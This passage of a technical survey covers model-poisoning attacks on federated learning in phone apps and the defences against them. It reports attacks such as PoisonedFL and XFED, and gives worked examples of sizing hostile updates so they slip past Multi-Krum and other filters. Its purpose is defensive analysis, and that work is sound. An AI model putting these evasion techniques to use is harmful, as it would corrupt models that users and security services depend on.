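| Photos | 1 compromised, 52 fake | $100 | 61.54 | 9.13 |
| Photos | 50 compromised | $5,000 | 73.68 | 14.41 |

On the handwriting task with the loose limit, compromised clients did about twice as much damage as fake ones but cost 95 times as much. On the photo task, 50 compromised clients made the model no more accurate than guessing. The tight limit greatly reduced that damage, but it also lowered accuracy from 83.68% to 78.86% when there was no attack.

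The dollar figures are based on hijacked connected devices, such as cameras or routers, rather than phones. Mozaffari and colleagues assumed that each device costs $1 and that only one in 100 runs the target app, so an attacker who needs 170 real clients must buy 17,000 devices. Any of the devices can serve as a fake client once the attacker installs the app on it. Phones would have different prices, but fake clients should still be much cheaper than compromised ones if nothing checks that clients are real.

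Norm bounding can become less effective as training goes on. Honest updates shrink as the model approaches its final form, while hostile ones stay at the maximum permitted length. If honest updates are 0.1 long and the limit is 0.5, each hostile update is five times as long. In a test on photos with 10% fake clients, this effect became considerable after about 1,500 of the 2,000 rounds.

In the photo test with 10% hostile clients, the hybrid attack's advantage over purely fake clients was largest against Multi-Krum, which discards updates that lie far from the others. The 112 purely fake clients caused a drop of only 1.32 points because Multi-Krum easily excluded them. When the attacker compromised one real client and trained an image generator on its data, that client and 110 fake ones caused a drop of 35.20 points. The hybrid attack cost an estimated $111, compared with $112 for the purely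 fake attack.

With five compromised clients, the loss was 6.52 points when the fake clients used copies of their data and 47.79 points when they used new images generated from it. An attacker could also do without compromised clients if suitable public data existed, as it does for malware detection, where researchers share large collections of Android apps. But the experiment used only images, so it doesn't show how well generated app records or typing patterns would work.

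Mozaffari and colleagues accept that large services such as Gboard and Siri can keep out large numbers of fake clients, but they consider apps built on other companies' federated learning software more exposed.

### Fake clients that keep pushing the same way

The purely fake clients in that cost comparison used a fairly simple attack called MPAF, which repeatedly pulls the global model towards a randomly chosen bad one. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that MPAF partly cancels its own effect. In a test on handwritten digits, its changes to more than 35% of the parameters reversed direction from one round to the next.

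Their attack, PoisonedFL, avoids this by choosing a random direction, up or down, for each parameter at the start and keeping it throughout training. Suppose a defence limits the fake clients to moving a parameter by 0.01 per round. Without opposing updates from honest phones, 1,000 moves in the same direction would shift it by 10. With a new random direction each round, most of the moves would cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.3.

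The attackers also adjust the size of their updates without knowing which defence the server uses. They compare successive global models and count how many parameters moved in the chosen direction. If about half did, as would happen by chance, the server is probably filtering out their updates, so they send smaller ones. They don't need any real user's data, because they can roughly estimate honest updates from the global models.

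Xie and colleagues added 240 fake clients to 1,200 genuine ones, and the server picked 10% of the clients in each round. They tested plain averaging and eight defences on five datasets, for 45 combinations. In 29 of them, the final model did little better than random guessing, or worse. With norm bounding, error rose from 26.17% to 95.54% on FEMNIST and from 2.33% to 90.26% on the handwritten digits. MPAF raised the error on those digits only to 31.02%, so the cost comparison probably understates what fake clients can do.

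The researchers then built a defence to detect clients whose directions never changed, and defeated it by having the fake clients flip a small share of the directions in each round.

These results differ greatly from those of Shejwalkar and colleagues, but the two experiments tested very different conditions. Fake clients made up one in six participants here, while Shejwalkar and colleagues considered one malicious client in 10,000 realistic for model poisoning and assumed that operators could keep fakes out. Xie and colleagues also tried fewer fake clients, down to 1% of the number of genuine ones, and the attack did less damage. They measured the final model instead of the best one, which makes any attack that builds up over time look stronger.

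### Compromised phones that act alone

Many attacks need hostile clients to coordinate in every round, which could expose them. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) tested whether compromised clients could attack without communicating with each other, as they might if the same malware had infected each phone separately.

Each hostile client first trains the model honestly. In the most effective version of XFED, it then shrinks all the trained model's parameters by the same proportion. For example, a model with two parameters, 3 and 4, has a length of 5. To shift it by 0.5, the client multiplies both by 0.9 and sends 2.7 and 3.6. Every client starts the round from the same global model, so the hostile clients all shift their models in nearly the same direction without exchanging messages.

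To choose the size of the shift, the client takes the typical change in the global model between recent rounds and adds a margin based on how much that change varies. The aim is to do as much damage as possible while staying within the range a defence would accept as normal.

In a simulation with 10,000 clients, 100 of which took part in each round, the model classified customers by their purchases with about 75% accuracy without an attack. When the server used a defence called SignGuard, the XFED attack reduced accuracy by 22 percentage points with 5% of clients hostile and by 73 points with 20%. With the Multi-Krum defence, accuracy fell by 40 points when 20% of clients were hostile. The most reliable defence was FLTrust, which compares clients' updates with one that the server computes from a small dataset of its own. With FLTrust, accuracy fell by less than 3 points.

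One of the smaller tests used real movement data from phones carried by thirty people. The model had to recognise activities such as walking and sitting. Six hostile clients cut the accuracy of plain averaging from about 97% to 37%. Taking the median of the clients' values instead of the average reduced the loss to 12 percentage points. Continuous authentication can use the same motion sensors, but it has to distinguish people, which is a different task from recognising activities.

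Mouri and colleagues reject the claim that plain averaging is enough to protect real systems. They are probably right, but their experiments don't settle the dispute. The smallest share of hostile participants they tested was 1%, and most tests used 20%. They also didn't test norm bounding alone, the defence that gave the best protection for the resources it used in the earlier study. One of the rules they defeated does shrink oversized updates, but it then sorts the updates into two groups and keeps only the larger one.

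Their tests also cast doubt on how widely PoisonedFL works. On handwritten digits with Multi-Krum, it raised error by less than 5 points, while Xie and colleagues had reported a rise of 73 points. Mouri and colleagues say the attack is very sensitive to its settings. Their test also ran for only 275 rounds, which gave the attack less time to work, since its effect builds up slowly.

### A billion private phones or a company's own fleet

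All four studies simulated their clients with public datasets because the data in real federations is proprietary. They therefore measure how much damage an attacker could do with a given share of clients, not how often anyone has tried. Google's published reports don't include how often such attacks are attempted either.

The share of hostile phones matters more than any other setting in these experiments, and it depends heavily on the size of the federation. One compromised phone is negligible among a billion, but it is 0.5% of the clients when a company trains a threat detector on 200 phones of its own. That is 50 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for model poisoning. If a phishing campaign compromised ten employees' phones, the share would reach 5%, the level at which XFED and the attacks on photos did serious damage.

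The reassuring results from Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore apply best to keyboard apps on private phones. NIST's model suits a company that manages its own phones. Such a company can refuse any device it hasn't enrolled, which should keep out most fake clients, but it has far fewer uncompromised phones to offset the ones an attacker controls.

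## Defences: checking the phone and checking its contribution

An operator can check a phone before admitting it to training, then limit or inspect what the phone contributes. Zero trust applies most directly to admission, because Android and iOS already supply device evidence that a policy engine can use.

### What Play Integrity and App Attest check

Google's Play Integrity service gives an app's server a verdict on the app and the phone. According to the Android Developers Blog (2025), one part of the verdict shows whether the app is the unmodified version that Google Play recognises. This should catch a keyboard app rewritten to send forged updates. Another part shows whether the app is running on a genuine certified device, which should catch an emulator, a program that imitates a phone on a computer.

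The device verdict has three levels. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* gives the rules that have applied since May 2025:

| Level | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Basic | The check ran on a physical Android device, whose owner may have unlocked or altered the operating system |
| Device | The device is certified, and it started up with the manufacturer's approved software |
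| Strong | The device also had security updates within the past year |

The evidence comes from a key in the phone's secure hardware. On Android 12 and earlier, only part of it does.

The middle level is a sensible minimum for federated learning. At the basic level, Google can't rule out that a real phone is relaying messages for a virtual one, so an attacker could still run fake clients. The strong level excludes many honest users. Google estimated the update requirement cut strong verdicts by about 14.5%. A threat detector trained only on recently updated phones would also learn little from outdated ones, which are the easiest to attack.

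Apple's equivalent is App Attest. The app creates a key in the Secure Enclave, the iPhone's security hardware, and asks Apple to certify it. The developer's server sends a fresh challenge so nobody can reuse an old response. According to Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server*, the server verifies the response and extracts a public key to check later messages. The app can sign a fingerprint of each request, so a federated learning server could require a signature on every update.

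### What a genuine phone can still do

Neither service checks whether the phone's data is true, so someone who repeatedly types a false phrase into a genuine keyboard passes both services' tests.

Malware can also compromise a phone after it starts up normally. Apple's *DeviceCheck* says that App Attest "can't definitively pinpoint a device with a compromised operating system" and recommends using the result as one part of a risk assessment. Attackers can steal an attestation key from a genuine phone and use it to make another device appear genuine. Google changes its verdicts automatically when it finds evidence of a compromised key or excessive activity, but an attacker may have some time before that happens.

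A stricter design would run the training in secure hardware and attest to the code that produced each update. Daly and colleagues cite OpenFL, an Intel system that does this on computers with Intel's SGX. Phones have secure hardware for protecting keys, but ordinary apps generally can't train a model inside it. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, gave this as one reason Google attests to its servers' code but only publishes the phone's. The other reason was that the phone's code has to fit into existing apps, some of them proprietary. Even a fully attested training run would still learn from any false data the phone gave it.

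Attestation makes an attack more expensive. Mozaffari and colleagues priced a fake client at about $1, assuming any hijacked device could run one. If each client needs its own certified phone, the attacker has to buy, rent or hijack phones. Smaller operators also face a limit on how many checks they can run. Google allows an app 10,000 Play Integrity requests a day by default, enough for one cohort of 6,500 phones but not two. Developers who publish on Google Play can ask for more.

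Apple also lets a developer store two bits of information about each device, for example to mark it as fraudulent, without learning who owns it. An anonymous federation could use these bits to record which phones have sent harmful updates. But the server would have to know which phones those were, and secure aggregation hides each phone's update from it.

### How many devices criminals control

The size of botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices, gives some idea of how many clients an attacker could supply. The largest figures come from cheap devices that Google never certified. Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) put that botnet at over 10 million devices, which ran Android's open-source software without Google's protections and were sold with the malware already installed. SecurityWeek's *Google Sues Operators of 10-Million-Device Badbox 2.0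 Botnet* reported that Google Play Protect kept the malware off devices running Google's services.

In a federation of a billion devices that admits any device, the botnet's ten million would make up 1%. That is ten times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for data poisoning, and 100 times their figure for model poisoning. However, uncertified devices should fail Play Integrity's device check, so a federation that requires certified phones should admit almost none of the botnet.

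The botnet has since returned. In *BADBOX 3.0 Returns as the Biggest Ad Fraud Operation Ever Disclosed*, Faisal (2026) reported that the company HUMAN Security had found the new version preinstalled on uncertified phones, tablets and TV boxes.

The XCPE botnet is more worrying for attestation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) blamed the manufacturer Videostrong for deliberately putting a backdoor on more than 1.3 million TV boxes. According to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026), Google requires Android manufacturers to pass security tests, but Videostrong found a way to load the malware just after a box first started. Google has since fixed that weakness and cut ties with the company.

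The tests and the cut ties suggest that at least some of the boxes were certified, though neither account states this outright. If so, an infected box might have passed an attestation check. The 1.3 million boxes would be 0.13% of a billion clients, slightly above Shejwalkar and colleagues' limit for data poisoning. But they were TV boxes, and the dispute over realistic attacks depends on how many certified phones criminals control, which none of these figures measures.

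The criminals made money from advertising fraud and from renting out people's internet connections. There is no obvious buyer for a poisoned keyboard model, but a botnet's operators would profit directly if a malware detector stopped recognising their software.

### Three rules for limiting a bad update

Robust aggregation combines updates in a way that limits the effect of a few bad ones. Suppose five honest phones send 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for one parameter, which average 0.3. If a sixth, hostile phone sends −9, the plain average falls to −1.25.

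- **Norm bounding** shrinks any update longer than a limit, exactly as clipping does in differential privacy. With a limit of 0.5, the −9 becomes −0.5 and the average is 0.17.
- **Trimmed mean** drops the highest and lowest values for each parameter. Here it drops −9 and 0.5, and the average of the rest is 0.25.
- **Multi-Krum** scores each update by its distance from its nearest neighbours and keeps the updates with the lowest scores. With six phones and one assumed hostile, it adds up the squared distances to the three nearest. The score is 0.06 for the update of 0.3 and about 254 for −9. Dropping −9 gives an average of 0.3.

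An attacker could get past Multi-Krum, which looks best in this example, by sending a less conspicuous update, such as 0.05. The honest update of 0.5 would then be furthest from its neighbours, with a score of 0.14 against 0.0875 for the hostile update, so Multi-Krum would drop the honest phone and keep the hostile one.

| Rule | Result if the hostile phone sends −9 | Result if it sends 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
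| Plain average | −1.25 | 0.26 |
| Norm bounding | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The phone that sent 0.5 might be the only one exposed to a new kind of malware. Rules that discard unusual updates can therefore discard the information a threat detector most needs. Norm bounding keeps every phone's contribution, but it limits only the length of an update, not its direction.

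### How far small pushes can move a model

Norm bounding limits how much each hostile phone can change the model in one round, but small changes can add up over many rounds. Let τ be the limit on an update's length and p the share of hostile phones in each cohort. If all phones count equally, the hostile ones can move the average by at most pτ per round, so over T rounds they can move the model by at most pτT.

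With p = 0.1%, that is 0.001τ per round. Over the 3,000 rounds that Google used for its Japanese keyboard model, it comes to

0.001 × τ × 3,000 = 3τ

The attackers could therefore move the model three times as far as the longest update a single phone may send (3τ). This assumes that they always push in the same direction, the server applies the average unchanged and nothing pulls the model back. If a company had ten compromised phones out of 200, or 5%, the limit would be 150τ.

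For common inputs, updates from honest phones counteract an attack. If those updates average only 0.001τ in the opposite direction, they would cancel an attack by 0.1% of phones. There may be no such correction for rare inputs, which backdoors can target, so the 3τ limit is much more reassuring about a model's general accuracy than about backdoors.

### A benchmark of 17 defences

In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks against 17 defences. They used handwritten digits and small photos, two training methods, and even and uneven data, for a total of 2,040 combinations. For some of the defences, the table gives average accuracy under model poisoning and average attack success, which is the share of targeted inputs that the model misclassified as the attacker wanted.

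| Rule | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, photos | Attack success, digits | Attack success, photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Norm bounding | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |

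Without an attack, accuracy averaged 95.1% on digits and 71.2% on photos. Norm bounding recovered some of the accuracy lost to model poisoning, but it barely reduced the success of targeted attacks, which fits the reasoning about rare inputs.

FLTrust did best against model poisoning. The server computes its own update from a small clean dataset, ignores any client update that points away from its own, and scales the others to the same length. A security company with an archive of known malware could do this easily. Doing it for a model that verifies phone owners would be harder, because the company would first have to collect voice or movement data from volunteers. FLAME groups updates by direction, keeps the largest group, shortens long updates and adds noise.

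Uneven data weakened every defence against model poisoning. On digits, Multi-Krum's accuracy fell from 67.9% with even data to 46.5% with uneven data, while FLTrust's fell only from 94.4% to 89.6%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that almost no robust defence exists for uneven data, the kind phones have.

The benchmark is a better guide to small federations than to Gboard. Its simulations had at most a few dozen clients, all of which joined every round. When Zhang and colleagues varied the share of hostile clients, the lowest value they tried was 10%. This probably explains why trimmed mean and Multi-Krum did so much worse in the benchmark than in the tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues, where at most 1% of clients were hostile.

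Multi-Krum's good results against targeted attacks also depend on hostile clients poisoning a large share of their data. In the benchmark, they normally poisoned 20 of every 64 training images. *DROP* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) tested hostile clients that poisoned only about 1.25% of their data, so that their updates looked nearly normal. The attackers controlled 20% of clients and tried to make a photo classifier mistake one kind of object for another.

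Syros and colleagues chose ten combinations of ordinary training settings, such as batch size and number of passes over the data, under which the attack succeeded more than 85% of the time without a defence. None of seven existing defences, including Multi-Krum, FLTrust and FLAME, protected consistently across all ten. Their own defence cut the average success rate to 1.93%. It tracks each client's behaviour over many rounds, so it suits a company's fleet better than phones that take part only once. Uneven data remained a problem for it too.

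In *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) broke several newer clipping and filtering rules, including FLAME, by adjusting hostile updates until they just passed the filter.

### When the server can't see the updates

Multi-Krum, trimmed mean and FLTrust all require access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server. For the same reason, the server can't apply norm bounding itself. It can ask each phone to limit the size of its own update, but an attacker who controls a phone can ignore the request.

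In federated learning, privacy and zero trust conflict most directly over whether the operator can read the updates phones send. An operator that reads updates to look for attacks could also reconstruct the data behind them, but if it can't read them, it has to accept whatever an admitted phone sends. Researchers have proposed several ways to preserve some privacy and still check updates to some extent.

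### Proofs about hidden updates

Here, a zero-knowledge proof shows that a hidden update stays within a limit, without revealing anything else about the update.

Suppose a phone has to prove that its number is between 0 and 7. It first sends a commitment, which fixes the number without revealing it. Every whole number from 0 to 7 can be written with three binary digits (5 is 101), so the phone commits to each digit and proves that each one is 0 or 1. It then proves that four times the first digit, plus twice the second, plus the third equals the committed number. A phone with the number 13 can't do this, because 13 needs four binary digits. The phone must also prove that its masked message contains the committed number. To limit the length of a whole update, the phone proves that the sum of the squares of the update's numbers is at most τ².

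Three research systems, RoFL, EIFFeL and ACORN, add checks like these to secure aggregation. RoFL and ACORN limit the size of updates. EIFFeL allows more general tests, such as whether an update agrees with a reference update from the server, and removes updates that fail. Its clients check secret pieces of one another's updates, so each client's work grows with the size of the cohort.

Such proofs have become much more efficient since 2017. EIFFeL's published test took 2.4 seconds per round with 100 clients, 10% of them hostile, on a small model for handwritten digits. ACORN needed under 80 seconds of computing per client for an update of 250,000 numbers, and the proofs added only about 10% to the traffic. If computing time grew in proportion to the update's size, Gboard's early predictor, with 1.4 million parameters, would need about seven and a half minutes per phone. An idle phone on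 a charger could manage that, but more phones would drop out of such a long round.

These proofs restore norm bounding, with the same weaknesses. The hostile update of 0.05 in the earlier example would pass because it is within any reasonable limit. Multi-Krum is harder to reproduce this way because it compares each phone's update with the others, and no phone can see the other phones' updates.

### Inspection inside a TEE

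A TEE on the server can decrypt the updates, apply any rule to them and release only the result. According to *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, this takes less work on each phone than cryptographic secure aggregation, and the work doesn't grow with the number of participants. The TEE can also add the noise for differential privacy in place of the phones, so fake clients can't weaken the privacy guarantee by leaving out their share.

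A TEE alone doesn't stop an operator from restarting it from an old saved state and rerunning a round with different phones. In the paper's design, a random group of phones audits each round before the TEE finishes combining the updates. An operator that controls some of the phones can't choose the auditors, and the researchers can set the chance of a false record passing at about one in 100 million. In their experiments, the audit added a small, fixed amount of work for each phone.

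Inspecting updates in a TEE relies on the hardware and can require a lot of computation. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, or about 21 million pairs in a cohort of 6,500 phones. Norm bounding needs only one calculation per phone.

Multi-Krum is also hard to combine with differential privacy, which needs a fixed limit on each person's effect. In the earlier example, changing one phone's update from −9 to 0.05 also caused Multi-Krum to drop a different phone, which makes one person's effect harder to limit. Norm bounding avoids this problem because it is the same operation as the clipping that sets the limit in differential privacy.

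### Differential privacy as a limit on poisoning

Differential privacy limits one person's influence on the model's results, including results an attacker wants, such as a keyboard that suggests a false phrase. It therefore also limits poisoning, provided that something forces hostile phones to obey the clipping limit.

The bell-curve comparison used for membership inference gives the size of this limit. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that training produces the false suggestion without the attacker's phones. If k hostile phones join and the model has a zCDP of ρ, the chance is at most

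Φ(k√(2ρ) − 3.09)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For Google's new English keyboard model, with ρ = 0.215, the limits are:

| Hostile phones | Highest possible chance of the false suggestion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 3.8% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 5 | 57% |
| 10 | 99.97% |

These figures are upper limits, and ten phones among millions would probably achieve far less. But the proof gives useful protection only against a few phones, not against a botnet or ten compromised phones in a company's fleet.

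Experiments support this. One defence in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, CRFL, clips the model and adds noise to it to certify its resistance to backdoors. With CRFL, targeted attacks succeeded 76.0% of the time on digits and 63.4% on photos, compared with 76.7% and 57.9% with plain averaging. More noise might have helped, but it would also have made the model less accurate.

### When phones upload data instead of updates

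In Gboard's newer system, phones upload training examples, so a hostile phone can falsify its data but can't forge an update. This is an inference from the design, because Daly and colleagues don't discuss poisoning of their own system.

If it is right, the change removes the scaling attack. The TEE program also does the clipping, so a hostile phone can't skip it, and the limits in the table above apply without zero-knowledge proofs. The program could also cap the number of examples it accepts from each upload, and search thousands of uploads for the same odd phrase without showing anyone's typing to Google's staff.

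A filter like this would have a weakness, because attackers can also read the published training program. Engineers could keep part of the filter secret by loading it while the program runs, but auditors could not then judge whether that part was fair or effective.

False data may still be enough to plant a backdoor on rare inputs, and each false upload could look like ordinary typing.

The number of uploads matters as much as their contents. In the 2024 design by Eichner and colleagues, a phone uses its own log of past contributions to enforce limits such as one contribution every 24 hours. A compromised phone could ignore or erase that log. Google trained its English model on 11.8 million uploads, so an attacker would need to send 11,800 to account for 0.1% of them. If nothing else limited repeat uploads, 100 phones could do this by sending 118 each.
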